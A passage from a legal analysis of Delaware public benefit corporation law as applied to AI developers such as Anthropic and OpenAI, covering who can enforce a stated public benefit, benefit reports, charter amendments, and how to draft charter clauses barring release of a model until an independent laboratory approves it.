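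A true limitation on the company's business would have more effect. If a charter restricted a company to making software that detects AI misuse, a shareholder could challenge the sale of a general chatbot without proving anything about the directors' deliberations, because the judge would compare the product with the permitted business. But the company could still release a detection tool that it had never tested. Limiting the type of business would also not help a developer that wants to sell general-purpose models safely. That developer would need to limit its power to release a model that has failed a stated test, which would be a conduct provision, not a narrower description of the public benefit.

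## Who can enforce a specific benefit, and who can rewrite it?

Only shareholders who own a minimum amount of stock can sue the board of a Delaware PBC for neglecting its public benefit. The people who stand to gain from the benefit have no claim. The board and the holders of a majority of the votes can together reword or delete the benefit at any time.

### The ownership test in section 367

Section 367 of the Delaware Code bars any suit to enforce the balancing requirement unless the plaintiffs together own at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they file. If the company's shares trade on a national exchange, the plaintiffs need at least 2% of the shares or $2 million in market value, whichever is less.

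For a large AI developer the difference is very large. Anthropic had not yet listed its shares in May 2026, when it raised money at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Two percent of the company was then worth $19.3 billion. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each of the seven co-founders owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and that a block of 846.8 million shares is about 5% of the company. On those figures each founder has roughly 1.4%, so a founder who thought the board was neglecting safety would have needed another shareholder's support to reach 2%.

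CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, at an offer price of $83 a share. At that price, the new $2 million minimum equals about 24,100 shares. The company was worth $1.5 trillion when trading began, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026), so a 2% stake would have cost $30 billion, or 15,000 times the new minimum. Only a few giant investors could have met the test before the listing, but now a wealthy individual can, as can two hundred employees who together hold $10,000 of shares each.

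The test counts shares, not votes, so the trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors could not use its single share to bring a balancing suit. Anthropic created this Long-Term Benefit Trust to help ensure that the company balances its goals responsibly, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public. The trust's share has no economic rights, is far less than 2% of the company, and could hardly have a market value of $2 million. The trust can remove the directors it elected, which is a more useful power, but it would have to buy ordinary stock before it could ask a judge to review what they did.

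Shareholders who own enough stock must usually meet other conditions too, because most balancing suits would be derivative, meaning that a shareholder sues on the company's behalf over a wrong done to the company. Section 367 leaves the usual conditions for derivative suits in place, including the rule in section 327 that the plaintiff must have owned shares when the events happened. A safety organization that bought $2 million of stock the day after a reckless launch could not bring a derivative suit over it. Plaintiffs must also ask the board to pursue the claim itself, or explain why asking would be pointless.

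Section 367 was titled "Derivative suits" when Alexander published his guidebook in 2016. In 2020, legislators widened it to cover individual suits and every other kind, so a shareholder can no longer avoid the ownership minimum by framing a complaint as an individual suit.

The test in section 367 still applies only to suits that enforce the balancing requirement. Suppose a charter also forbade the company to release a model before a named laboratory had tested it. A shareholder with one share could argue that a suit over that ban has nothing to do with balancing. The company would reply that the ban exists to promote the public benefit, and that the shareholder is trying to avoid the test. The section's wording favors the shareholder, because a judge could find that the company broke the ban without considering how the board weighed competing interests.

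### Shareholders as the only enforcers

Section 365(b) rules out any duty to the beneficiaries as such, which is understandable. If every beneficiary could sue, a company whose stated benefit covers all of humanity would have eight billion potential plaintiffs, and few investors would put money into it.

But the rule leaves enforcement to shareholders, who profit from the conduct they would be suing over. A shareholder who sues to delay a dangerous launch is asking the company to earn less, and would at best win a court order and no money. Pension funds and index funds can afford to sue but rarely have a reason to. Employees of an AI developer may be better placed to sue, since many own stock and some will know how the safety tests went, though they would be risking their jobs.

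*A Strong First Step* points out that shareholders can, in theory, sue a benefit corporation for giving profit too little weight as well as too much. A hedge fund with $2 million of Anthropic stock could claim that the board spends too much on safety. In such a suit the safe harbor would help safety, because it protects a careful decision to delay a model as much as a careful decision to launch one.

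Founders who want a particular safety organization to be able to sue could give it stock. In a private company worth $965 billion, the stock would have to be worth $19.3 billion. In a listed company, slightly more than $2 million would be enough, with the excess allowing for a fall in the share price before the organization sued. The organization would then have to keep the stock, which would give it a financial interest in the company's success.

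Other countries have tried restrictions that depend less on lawsuits. *A Strong First Step* describes a contribution to the same symposium by Dana Brakman Reiser, a law professor who thinks benefit corporations cannot earn the public's trust without firmer rules. She points to Britain's community interest companies, which face a cap on dividends to investors, and to Romanian social enterprises, which must spend a fixed percentage of their profits on their social purpose. She concedes that such rules may stop a business from raising enough money to grow. That would matter a great deal to a leading AI developer such as Anthropic, which raised $81.3 billion in its offering, according to CBS News. Investors would probably have paid much less for shares with a dividend cap.

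### What a court could order

The PBC sections do not list remedies, so a judge would rely on the Court of Chancery's general powers. The judge could declare that the board had failed to balance the three interests, order it to reconsider with the information it had ignored, or stop a launch until it did. The judge is much less likely to order a particular safety test, because the duty to balance does not specify one.

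Plaintiffs who want to stop a launch need a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts until the judge can decide the case. They must show that they will probably win, that waiting would cause harm no later ruling could repair, and that this harm outweighs the harm the order would cause. They normally also have to post security, a sum that compensates the company if the order proves mistaken. The hypothetical developer would lose $400 million from a three-month delay, so its lawyers would ask for security many times larger than the plaintiffs' $2 million stake. The judge could set a lower figure, but plaintiffs could not count on that.

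They would also have to act quickly. An outside shareholder may learn of a launch only on the day it happens, and the Court of Chancery, though fast for an American court, needs days or weeks to hear an urgent case.

A narrow benefit would help a court write an injunction, which has to be clear enough for the people it binds to know whether they are obeying it. "The board shall review the results of the biological-weapons tests before it approves the release" would be clear enough, and a judge could derive it fairly naturally from a charter that names reducing biological risk. A judge would find it much harder to derive a clear order from "the benefit of humanity."

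There is almost no record of how judges would use these powers. When Dorff wrote *A Strong First Step*, he found no reported opinion on the governance of a benefit corporation in any state. In *Drakes Landing*, a Delaware court has since ruled on that subject, but not on the enforcement of a named benefit. Some disputes may have been settled privately, and a warning from a large shareholder may occasionally have changed a board's mind, but neither would appear in the public record.

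### The benefit enforcement proceeding

B Lab's Model Legislation allows only one kind of lawsuit over a company's benefit duties, called a benefit enforcement proceeding. The proceeding covers a failure to "pursue or create" the general benefit or a specific benefit named in the articles, and any breach of the duties the legislation places on directors.

A plaintiff in Delaware has to challenge how the directors balanced three interests, while a plaintiff under the Model Legislation can start from what the company did about its benefit. Suppose a developer named protection from biological weapons as its specific benefit, then closed its biosecurity team without giving anyone else the work. The plaintiff could present the closure as a failure to pursue the benefit without first obtaining the board's minutes. The business judgment rule would still protect directors who pursued the benefit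 slowly or by an unpopular method, so a proceeding under the Model Legislation is most useful against a company that has more or less stopped pursuing its benefit.

The company may bring the proceeding, though it is unlikely to do so against its own leaders. Shareholders may also bring it if they owned at least 2% of any class of shares when the events took place, and so may people who own at least 5% of a parent company. Earlier versions of the Model Legislation let any shareholder or director sue, and California still does. For a private company, the 2% rule is easier to satisfy than Delaware's, because a class may be much smaller than the whole company. For a large listed company, it is far harder to satisfy, because the Model Legislation has no $2 million alternative.

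The template also allows a suit by anyone else whom the articles or bylaws specify. Founders could therefore name an outside safety body:

*The Institute may commence and maintain a benefit enforcement proceeding concerning the Corporation's specific public benefit of protecting the public from biological weapons.*

This would fix the main weakness of enforcement by shareholders, because the institute would lose nothing if the company's profits fell. But the right to sue is of little use if the institute does not know what the company is doing or cannot afford lawyers, so the articles should also give it access to test results and require the company to pay the institute's reasonable legal costs. Founders should name a successor that does not depend on the company for funding, in case the institute closes. They should put the clause in the articles rather than the bylaws, which directors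 can often change on their own.

Under the Model Legislation, neither the company nor its directors are liable for monetary damages for a failure to pursue or create a benefit. Without damages, a plaintiff can win only a court order and some publicity, and lawyers who work for a share of the award have no reason to take the case. The ban on damages does not affect claims under other laws. If a developer's carelessness contributed to an attack, the victims could still sue for negligence, whatever the company's articles contained.

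Founders in Delaware cannot copy the clause for the institute, because Section 367 applies the ownership test to any action that enforces the balancing requirement, and a charter cannot override the statute. They could give the institute stock. They could also have the company sign a contract promising the institute access to models and a test before each release. The institute could then sue as a party to the contract, and the company could not remove the promise by amending its charter.

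### The report to shareholders

Anyone who wants to enforce a benefit first needs to know whether the company is neglecting it. In Delaware, the obvious place to look is the statement that section 366 requires every two years. It must cover the named benefit and the interests of the people the company materially affects. The invented entries below show how two honest boards with different benefits might fill in the statement's four parts.

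| Part of the statement | Benefit: "to benefit humanity" | Benefit: "to reduce the risk that AI models help people make biological weapons" |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Bring useful AI to more people | Release no model that gives a novice serious help with a pathogen |
| Standards | Number of users and countries served | Share of dangerous questions that draw usable advice in tests by an outside laboratory |
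| Facts | Users rose from 40 million to 70 million | The share fell from 9% to 3%, and the laboratory tested four of five new models |
| Assessment | Excellent progress | Progress, though one model went out untested |

A shareholder could do very little with the statement about humanity, because more people did use the product and whether that benefited them is a matter of opinion. The statement about biological risk would give the shareholder grounds to question the directors about the fifth model. If the directors had no good answer, the shareholder would have the beginnings of a case that they were uninformed when they approved its release.

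A board could still choose standards that produce a flattering result. It might count how often a model refuses requests that openly mention a weapon, which almost any model would refuse, and leave out the disguised requests a real attacker would make. The experts the Associated Press interviewed for ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) thought Anthropic had wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expected the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. A company would then have a motive to choose an easier measure, so a shareholder should check whether the standards have changed since the previous statement.

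Founders can limit this freedom. Under section 366, the charter or bylaws may require the company to report more often, to publish the statement, and to use a third-party standard or obtain a third-party certification. For an AI developer, more frequent reporting is probably the most urgent of these, because a company could train, launch and withdraw a model in the two years between statements. A charter could require a statement every six months, or name an outside standard for biological-risk testing that the board may not replace.

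If the statement is late or missing, a shareholder could ask the court to order the company to produce it. The ownership test should not apply to such a suit, because the duty to report comes from section 366 and not from the balancing requirement. Even someone with a few shares might therefore be able to force a company to report what it has done about its benefit.

Publishing the statement would bring in another kind of enforcement. Federal securities law lets investors recover their losses, however few shares they own, if a listed company misled them about something important. Judges usually dismiss complaints about generally optimistic statements, such as a claim to be "committed to safety". They would be much less likely to dismiss a complaint about a false claim that an outside laboratory had tested every model. Investors would have to show that they lost money when the truth came out,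 so the law would protect the accuracy of the report rather than protect the public directly. But having to report test results accurately would give the company a reason to want good results.

Most states do not enforce the reporting duty, according to *A Strong First Step*, and this may help explain the low compliance that studies have found. Those studies looked for public reports, so they may have missed companies that sent reports only to their shareholders, as Delaware allows. The low figures also come mainly from small businesses with few outside investors. A listed AI developer has more lawyers and far more people watching it, so it is much more likely to fill its report with convenient figures than to forget to produce one.

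### How the two-thirds vote disappeared

Until 2020, a Delaware PBC could not change or delete a specific benefit without the approval of two-thirds of the outstanding voting shares. It needed the same approval for a merger that would leave its shareholders with stock in a company that had not adopted the same benefit. Alexander's guidebook has an appendix on when a company needed this vote.

The legislature removed the requirement in 2020, and section 363 now restricts only mergers with certain nonprofits. The change made it easier to enter the PBC form as well as to leave it, since an ordinary company had also needed two-thirds of the votes to become a PBC, and 90% under the original 2013 act. Both figures would have worried a company considering the form, because its investors could not be sure of getting out again. But the easier exit made the form less useful to anyone relying on the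 benefit.

The same legislation weakened the position of shareholders who sue. Before 2020, disinterested directors were protected from a finding of bad faith for failing to balance competing interests only if the charter said so. They now have that protection by default.

A PBC today changes its benefit the way it changes any other important part of its charter, with a board resolution and a majority of the outstanding votes. Dammann writes that a "simple charter amendment" turns it back into an ordinary company. In a company with 100 million votes, shareholders once needed 33.4 million to block such a change, and now need 50 million.

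Anthropic's voting structure shows how much the old rule could have mattered. The co-founders jointly control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and the public shareholders have the other 49.9%. Anthropic warns them in its filing, in a passage Lichtenberg quotes, that they generally cannot affect the outcome of a vote. The founders could supply all the shareholder votes needed to change the benefit under a bare majority rule, but would also have needed about a third of the public votes under a two-thirds rule. An amendment still has to begin with the board, where the trust elects the majority, so the trust's directors could refuse to propose it. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

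Directors voting on whether to delete a benefit must still weigh that benefit, because the company is a PBC when they vote. This duty is a weak obstacle, since a board that took advice, discussed the likely effects and concluded that the company needed more freedom to compete would have a good claim to the safe harbor. The company could also amend its charter while a shareholder was suing over the old wording, which would leave the judge with little reason to order the board to pursue the benefit in future.

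The directors can also reach the same result without editing the benefit, by merging the PBC into an ordinary company or converting it into a company under another state's law. Either step requires the approval of a majority of the outstanding votes.

### What an amendment can do to a precise promise

Fast-growing companies change their charters often, because each new round of investment usually requires new classes of shares. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous October account of the company's charter, Anthropic had amended the charter only weeks earlier and would probably do so again before its shares began trading. A private company can collect signatures instead of holding a meeting to vote, and it can replace its specific benefit in the same document that creates the new shares. An investor who wanted the financing would have to accept or reject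 the whole document. Listed companies have less room to combine changes this way, because federal rules require separate votes on separate matters.

Anthropic has already reworded its public benefit statement at least once. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, found that the company's 2021 charter promised to develop AI for "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit. The new wording is arguably better for safety, because it draws attention to risks that would appear only after years of improvement. But the law gives humanity no say in such changes, even when they are for the worse.

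Founders can restore the protection that the legislature removed by writing a charter that requires two-thirds or 80% of the votes to alter the benefit. Section 242 then prevents shareholders from deleting that requirement with a smaller vote. Only four of the nineteen listed PBCs in Dammann's study had such a clause. The Model Legislation by default requires two-thirds of every class of shares to approve a change to a specific benefit or the end of benefit status. Even that rule gives little protection if the same few people hold most of each class. xAI, which began as a Nevada benefit corporation, gave up that status within about a year.

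A more reliable method is to require the consent of someone whose aims differ from the shareholders'. Before its listing, Anthropic protected the trust's special share this way. As loops describes it, the company could convert that share into an ordinary one only with the consent of the trust and a supermajority of several classes. A charter could create a similar veto over changes to the benefit, much as OpenAI gave its nonprofit parent consent rights over some decisions. The veto holder could also block a sensible change, such as replacing an outdated test, so founders need to choose someone who understands the subject and will answer promptly.

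Without a supermajority requirement or a veto, an ordinary amendment can remove a precise statement. A precise statement may also be more likely to be amended than a vague one, because a board has no need to delete a promise that doesn't constrain it. If a charter promises only to benefit humanity, directors can drop the company's work against biological weapons without a vote and without telling anyone. If the charter names biological weapons, they must keep doing something about them, risk a suit, or ask the shareholders to remove the words. An amendment leaves a document on file with the state, and a listed company has to announce the proposal before the vote, so employees, customers and lawmakers would know what the company intended to stop doing while they still had time to object.

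## Can a charter require or forbid particular safety measures?

A Delaware charter can very probably forbid a company from releasing an AI model until an outside laboratory has approved it. The statute allows founders to limit what directors may do, and Delaware's courts have been permissive about such limits. But no court appears to have ruled on a safety clause in a PBC's charter, so this answer is partly inference. Even a valid clause can fail if its drafters left a gap in it.

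### The sections that let a charter limit the board

Section 102(b)(1) of the Delaware Code lets a charter contain any provision for managing the business or for "creating, defining, limiting and regulating" the powers of the company, its directors and its shareholders, provided it is not "contrary to the laws of this State". Section 141(a) puts the board in charge of the company "except as may be otherwise provided" in the statute or the charter. If the charter takes a power away from the board, the person named in the charter exercises it instead. Section 141(a) does not require that person to be a director or a shareholder, so it could be a testing laboratory.

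Founders can't know in advance which models will turn out to be dangerous, but section 102(d) allows a charter provision to depend on facts outside the charter, including "a determination or action by any person or body". A laboratory's report can therefore trigger a ban on a model that didn't exist when the founders wrote the charter. The charter must state clearly and explicitly how the outside fact affects the provision. "If the laboratory reports a failure, the company shall not release the model" meets this requirement, but "the company shall take account of the laboratory's findings" does not.

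Under one of Section 102(d)'s exceptions, the provision that frees directors from paying damages cannot depend on outside facts. Founders therefore can't write a charter under which directors automatically lose that protection when a laboratory reports a failed test.

Founders who find an outright ban too severe can instead change the board's voting rules. Section 102(b)(4) of the Delaware Code lets a charter require more directors than usual to approve any corporate action, and section 141(d) lets it give some directors extra votes. If a seven-member board had to be unanimous before releasing a model that had failed a test, one worried director could stop the release, but the rule would have no effect if no director was worried.

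### How far courts have let charters go

The usual test for whether a charter provision is contrary to Delaware law comes from *Sterling v. Mayflower* (1952). The charter of a hotel company allowed directors with a personal interest in a deal to count towards the quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid meeting. Minority shareholders argued that this broke a judge-made rule, but the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the provision. According to FindLaw's *Jones Apparel*, the court held that a charter may depart from judge-made rules if it does not "transgress a statutory enactment" or a settled public policy. In *Stroud v. Grace* (1990), the Court of Chancery applied similar reasoning to a charter that required a 75% shareholder vote before the board could issue stock.

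Both charters left the board with some say, but the one in *Jones Apparel Group, Inc. v. Maxwell Shoe Company, Inc.* (Strine, 2004) left it none. Jones, a clothing company, wanted to buy Maxwell, a shoe company, and asked Maxwell's shareholders to remove their directors. The record date determines which shareholders can take part in such a vote. Maxwell's charter set it as the day the first written consent arrived. Maxwell's board chose an earlier date, then argued that the charter's rule was invalid because the statute gives boards the power to choose.

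Strine ruled against the board. Maxwell had pointed out that 48 sections of the statute expressly allow a charter to vary them and that the section on record dates does not. Strine replied that if founders could change only rules containing those "magic words", section 102(b)(1) would serve no purpose. He concluded that a judge should strike down a charter provision only if it violates a *mandatory* rule.

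A charter can't change some rules of corporate law. Strine cited two earlier cases in which judges had struck down charter provisions. One provision tried to abolish annual meetings and give all the directors three-year terms, and the other let only holders of 25% of the stock inspect the company's records. He also suspected that a charter might not be able to take away the board's role in approving mergers, though he didn't decide the point. A ban on releasing certain products is very different from any of these examples, and the statute has no rule that a company must be free to sell whatever its directors like.

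The most important recent case concerned Moelis & Company, an investment bank. Under an agreement with its founder, the board needed his consent for eighteen kinds of decision, including the annual budget, the appointment of senior officers and any new line of business that required more than $20 million. The Court of Chancery struck down most of the agreement in 2024 because its limits on the board were not in the charter. On January 20, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*), holding that the shareholder who challenged the agreement had sued too late. The court added, in a passage quoted in Saul Ewing's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Key Corporate Governance Ruling*, that the shareholder had identified no mandatory law that would have prevented the company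 from adopting the same terms by charter amendment.

Five months later, in *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc.*, Laster (2026) concluded that the Supreme Court had implicitly rejected the idea of a core of board power that even a charter cannot restrict. On his reading, a charter can control a board in great detail and impose positive obligations as well as vetoes. If an obligation conflicts with what the directors' fiduciary duties would otherwise require, the charter modifies those duties.

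This is very helpful to anyone drafting a safety clause, but it does not settle the question. Laster was approving a settlement that neither side opposed, and he drew implications from a ruling that expressly declined to decide whether the Moelis terms were valid. Neither company was a PBC. LexBlog's *Chancery's Deep Doctrinal Dive into the Definition of Voidable v. Void* (2026) notes that Laster expected the effect on disputes about board authority to be hard to predict.

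### Why the charter should not just cite the company's safety framework

A founder might prefer to put a single sentence in the charter: *the Corporation shall comply with its safety framework, as amended from time to time.* The charter would then bind the company to the framework, which could stay detailed and current.

A charter probably can't require safety measures by referring to a private agreement. Several provisions in the charter of N-able, a software company, were "subject to" an agreement with its largest investors, and the company argued that these words made the agreement part of the charter. Laster (2024) disagreed in *Seavitt v. N-able, Inc.*, holding that the statute lets a charter depend on outside facts but not on outside agreements. Anyone can look up a charter, but a private agreement may be secret. And if the agreement were part of the charter, the parties could in effect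 amend the charter by rewriting the agreement, without the shareholder vote that the statute requires.

A safety framework is a policy rather than an agreement, but the developer could argue that adopting it is a "determination" by the company, which section 102(d) mentions. Laster's point about amendments still applies fully, because by changing the framework the board would be rewriting a charter obligation at an ordinary meeting. Even if a court accepted the clause, it would give little protection, because directors could change the framework if they found it inconvenient.

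A similar gap affects OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building highly capable AI before OpenAI does. The promise is in a policy document that OpenAI has adopted as its guiding principles, but Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that it would have to be in the certificate of incorporation to bind the company legally.

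Founders should therefore write the rule into the charter and leave only the facts outside, such as whether the laboratory has found that the model gives dangerous help. If the charter instead requires whatever safeguards the framework currently requires, somebody else can change the rule by rewriting the framework.

### Does a ban conflict with the duty to balance?

The balancing requirement in section 365(a) creates an additional difficulty for a PBC. A challenger could argue that a safety clause settles the outcome before the directors have balanced anything. The clause would forbid a release even if delaying it would bankrupt the company. Section 365(a) does not contain the words "unless the charter provides otherwise", although the legislature used similar words two subsections later. Under section 361, where the PBC rules impose different requirements from the general corporation law,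 the PBC rules prevail.

The better view is that a ban on one act is compatible with balancing. In *Jones Apparel*, Strine rejected the same argument about missing words. Directors can balance interests only when choosing among the actions open to them, and every company is barred from some actions. MPower's loan agreements required it to hold a minimum amount of cash, but its directors could still balance the three interests when deciding how to raise the money. The PBC sections themselves let a charter require outside certification, whether or not the directors think it worth the cost.

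The argument for compatibility weakens as a clause dictates more of the directors' decisions. A charter that dictated every product, budget and appointment would leave a PBC's directors with nothing to balance. Laster read the Moelis ruling as allowing judges to consider each restriction separately, however many there were. But that case was about section 141(a), which allows charters to make exceptions, and section 365(a) has no similar wording.

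Much also depends on whether a clause forbids an act, requires one or restricts what the directors may think about.

| What the clause does | Example | Likely standing in a PBC's charter |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids an act | The company shall not release a model before a laboratory has approved it | Very probably valid |
| Requires an act | The company shall spend 5% of its revenue each year on preventing misuse | Probably valid, but hard for a court to supervise |
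| Excludes an interest | In decisions about releases, directors shall disregard the shareholders' financial interests | Doubtful, because section 365(a) requires directors to balance those interests |

A requirement to act can become impossible to meet, for example if the company runs out of money for research. A judge enforcing the requirement may also have to decide whether the company is meeting it well enough. Founders can often avoid these problems by rewriting the requirement as a condition. For example, "The company shall test every model" leaves room for arguments about the quality and timing of the tests. Changing it to "The company shall not release a model until the laboratory has tested it" has much the same effect, and a court can enforce it by stopping the release.

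An instruction to ignore shareholders' interests conflicts most directly with the statute. Its defenders can cite Laster's conclusion that a charter may modify directors' duties, but he was discussing judge-made duties, and the *Sterling* test gives founders more freedom to depart from judge-made rules than from statutes. Not For Private Gain nevertheless relied on section 102(b)(1) in May 2025 to ask for a charter under which OpenAI's directors would owe their primary duty to its mission. OpenAI's present charter has a narrower clause of this type for safety decisions. A ban on releasing the model avoids the conflict because directors can consider shareholders' interests and still be bound by it.

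### What happens if the company breaks the clause

*Jones Apparel* is a good guide to how a judge would approach a breach. Strine read the charter, found its wording "plainly mandatory" and held that the date set by Maxwell's board was invalid, without asking whether the board had been informed, disinterested or sensible. The case took eight weeks from filing to decision. A shareholder trying to stop a launch would need a temporary order much sooner, but would have an unusually simple case to present, namely that the company has released the model, or is about to, without the laboratory's approval.

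No authority settles whether the safe harbor in section 365(b) would protect the directors, so what follows is inference. The safe harbor covers "a decision implicating the balance requirement". The developer would argue that every release implicates that requirement because it affects both the public and the shareholders. The shareholder would reply that the charter had already removed this decision from the board, leaving nothing to balance. The shareholder's stronger argument seems to be that the safe harbor only deems directors to have satisfied their fiduciary duties. A claim that the company is violating its charter doesn't depend on those duties, so a court could block the release even if the directors had satisfied them.

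The same reasoning suggests that a shareholder with one share could sue, despite the ownership test in section 367. Founders can make this reading more likely to hold by keeping the clause out of the purpose article, which states the public benefit, and by saying that the clause applies regardless of how the board balances the three interests. A judge might still decide that section 367 applies.

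A breach might also affect the validity of what the company did. The Delaware Supreme Court's Moelis ruling treats acts "specifically prohibited by the corporation's charter" as void, and a company cannot defend a void act by showing that the shareholder waited too long to complain. But under the same ruling, an act is only *voidable*, meaning valid until a court sets it aside, if the company could have reached the same result lawfully. The developer could have amended its charter first, so a judge might well find an unapproved release only voidable. It is therefore safer for a shareholder to sue promptly. The distinction matters more for share issues and contracts, which a court can cancel, than for the release of an AI model.

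Directors who knowingly broke the ban would be in a worse position than directors who balanced competing interests badly, because section 102(b)(7) leaves directors liable for acts in bad faith. Honest directors would have a good defense if the laboratory was wrong, because section 141(e) fully protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert the company selected with reasonable care.

### Drafting the clause

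The hypothetical developer in the earlier examples released a model that had failed a test for dangerous biological advice. Its founders might have prevented this by including the following clause in the charter:

*The Corporation shall not release an AI model that has failed Test X until an independent laboratory confirms that the Corporation has remedied the failure.*

It looks strict, but a determined management could get around almost every phrase.

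The worst gap is in the words "has failed". An untested model hasn't failed, so the easiest way to comply is to skip the test. The clause should forbid release until the model has *passed*. Even then, the company could repeat the test until the model passed. If a model fails four runs out of five, the chance that it passes at least once in ten runs is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The laboratory should therefore run the test itself, or at least decide beforehand how many runs count.

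Both "Test X" and any fixed threshold for passing it will go out of date. A developer may train its models to do well on a familiar test, and a score that indicated danger in one year may be meaningless two years later, when the same information is easier to find elsewhere. The charter could let the laboratory replace the test, but an opponent would cite *Seavitt* and argue that an outsider was rewriting the charter. A safer approach is for the charter to specify the question, such as whether the model gives people without specialist training substantial help in making a biological weapon, and let the laboratory choose how to answer it. The laboratory's answer is then a determination by an outside body, which section 102(d) expressly allows.

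"Release" might not cover a preview for a few hundred customers, a private sale to one large client or use by the developer's own staff. A charter can define it as making the model available to anyone except employees and safety testers. That definition still omits internal use, which would be a serious gap if the danger is a model escaping human control rather than a criminal misusing it.

Because the clause says "an AI model," the company could make a small change and call the result a new model. A model could also pass with a strict filter that the company removes a month later. The clause needs to cover later versions and any weakening of the safeguards.

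"The Corporation" means only the company that filed the charter, so a subsidiary with its own charter could release the model instead. Investors' lawyers routinely deal with this, as in the N-able agreement, which required consent for actions by the company "or any of its Subsidiaries". A sale of the model to an outsider is harder to control. The best available tool is a requirement, like Ello's, that any buyer accept the same restrictions by contract. The founders could also start a sister company and move their researchers and computers there to build the next model. A clause about existing models wouldn't prevent that, so the charter might also require a special vote before the company transfers most of its AI business.

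A nominally independent laboratory may depend on the developer for most of its income. The charter could cap that share and let someone other than the managers choose the laboratory. It should also name a successor, because if the only laboratory closed or refused the work, the company could release nothing until it amended the charter. A laboratory might refuse for fear of being sued. Some lawyers, including Alexander, used to think that a charter could take power from a board only by giving it to someone who accepted a director's fiduciary duties. The shareholder in the Moelis case relied on this view, and Laster observes that the Supreme Court did not adopt it. As a precaution, the charter can extend the directors' protection from damages to the laboratory, because section 102(b)(7) covers anyone who exercises a board's powers under the charter.

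An emergency might justify an exception, for instance if a model that had failed the test were the best tool for designing a vaccine during an epidemic. A charter could borrow the exception in the *Dollens* settlement, which let Goosehead's board act without its founders' consent if the board reasonably determined that its fiduciary duties made this necessary. Laster thought the founders could hold the board to an objective standard of reasonableness. But a PBC's fiduciary duties include balancing the shareholders' interests, so directors might claim that a costly delay was an emergency. They would find it much harder to misuse an exception limited to a particular event and a particular user.

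With these repairs, the clause becomes considerably longer:

*Neither the Corporation nor any entity it controls shall make an AI model available to anyone except its own employees and safety testers until the Laboratory has determined that the model, with the safeguards in place at release, does not give people without specialist training substantial help in making a biological weapon. This restriction applies again to each later version and to any weakening of those safeguards. The Corporation shall not transfer a model to anyone who has not accepted this restriction in a contract that the Laboratory can enforce. In a declared public health emergency, the Laboratory may allow a public authority to use a model for up to thirty days.*

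The laboratory would still have to interpret "substantial help", and two good laboratories might disagree. A court would not have to interpret the phrase, because the charter makes release depend on the laboratory's determination. The judge would only have to decide whether an independent laboratory had made that determination. The drafters might regret that the clause does not require the company to withdraw a model if the laboratory later discovers that its approval was a mistake.

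### What special-purpose companies show

Restrictions like these are routine in finance. A property group that wants to borrow against a shopping mall often puts the mall in a separate "special-purpose" company. The lender wants to be sure trouble elsewhere in the group won't affect the mall. The company's founding documents therefore forbid it to run any other business, take on other debts or mix its money with that of its affiliates. They usually also forbid it to file for bankruptcy without the consent of an independent director or manager.

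The bankruptcy of General Growth Properties, one of the largest mall owners in the United States, tested these restrictions in 2009. The group took well over a hundred of its property companies into bankruptcy along with the parent, including some that were comfortably paying their debts. Several lenders protested that the documents were supposed to prevent exactly this. Shortly before the filing, the group had replaced many of the independent managers with people more experienced in restructuring, who then voted for bankruptcy.

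In *In re General Growth Properties* (2009), Judge Allan Gropper refused to dismiss the bankruptcy cases. The documents required the independent managers to consider only the interests of the property company and its creditors, as far as the law permitted. But they also gave the managers the same duties as directors of a Delaware corporation, who must consider the shareholders when the company is solvent. The shareholder here was the parent group, which needed the bankruptcy. The judge found that replacing the managers was not in bad faith, because the documents allowed it.

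Some of the restrictions worked. The property companies remained legally separate, and Gropper stressed that he was not pooling their assets and debts with those of the rest of the group. Two restrictions were weak. The managers' general duties overrode the instruction about whose interests to consider, and the group could replace the people who held the veto. Both weaknesses could recur in an AI developer's charter. If the developer's managers can dismiss the laboratory just before a launch and hire a friendlier one, the draft clause gives almost no protection.

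Lenders responded by asking for better terms, such as advance notice before a company replaces an independent manager and a rule that the manager can be removed only for a good reason. An AI developer's founders could adopt both terms, but it would be harder for them to give anyone a lender's incentive and power to enforce them. A lender has its own money at risk, receives regular reports and usually has a loan agreement that repeats the restrictions, so it can demand repayment if the borrower breaks them. The public has none of these advantages. The comparison is also imperfect because federal policy strongly favors access to bankruptcy, and no similar policy favors releasing AI models. Many of the property companies were also not corporations, and the law gives other business forms more freedom to change their managers' duties.

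### Rigidity, lawsuits and investors

Drafters who put a safety clause in a PBC's charter deliberately go against Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo's advice to leave out the means of achieving the public benefit. If the clause requires biological tests and the danger shifts to cyberattacks, the company will still have to pay for those tests, and its staff may treat the risks listed in the charter as the only ones that matter.

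Founders can avoid some of this rigidity. A clause that specifies a question and lets a laboratory choose the test will go out of date more slowly than one that names the test. Founders can also have the clause expire after, say, five years unless the shareholders renew it, though managers who disliked the clause would then only have to wait. But founders still have to choose the question now. This rigidity is a good reason to put only one or two restrictions in the charter, for dangers so severe that an unnecessary delay would be a tolerable mistake, and to leave everything else to the safety framework.

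A ban that any shareholder can enforce will also attract people who don't care about safety. Jones enforced Maxwell's charter because it wanted to take the company over. A competitor could buy one share of the developer and go to court before every launch. Section 102(f) bars the charter from making shareholders who lose such a case pay the company's legal costs. Shareholders' lawyers may also have a financial motive. The shareholder in *Dollens* asked for no damages, but his lawyers received $950,000 for winning changes to an agreement.

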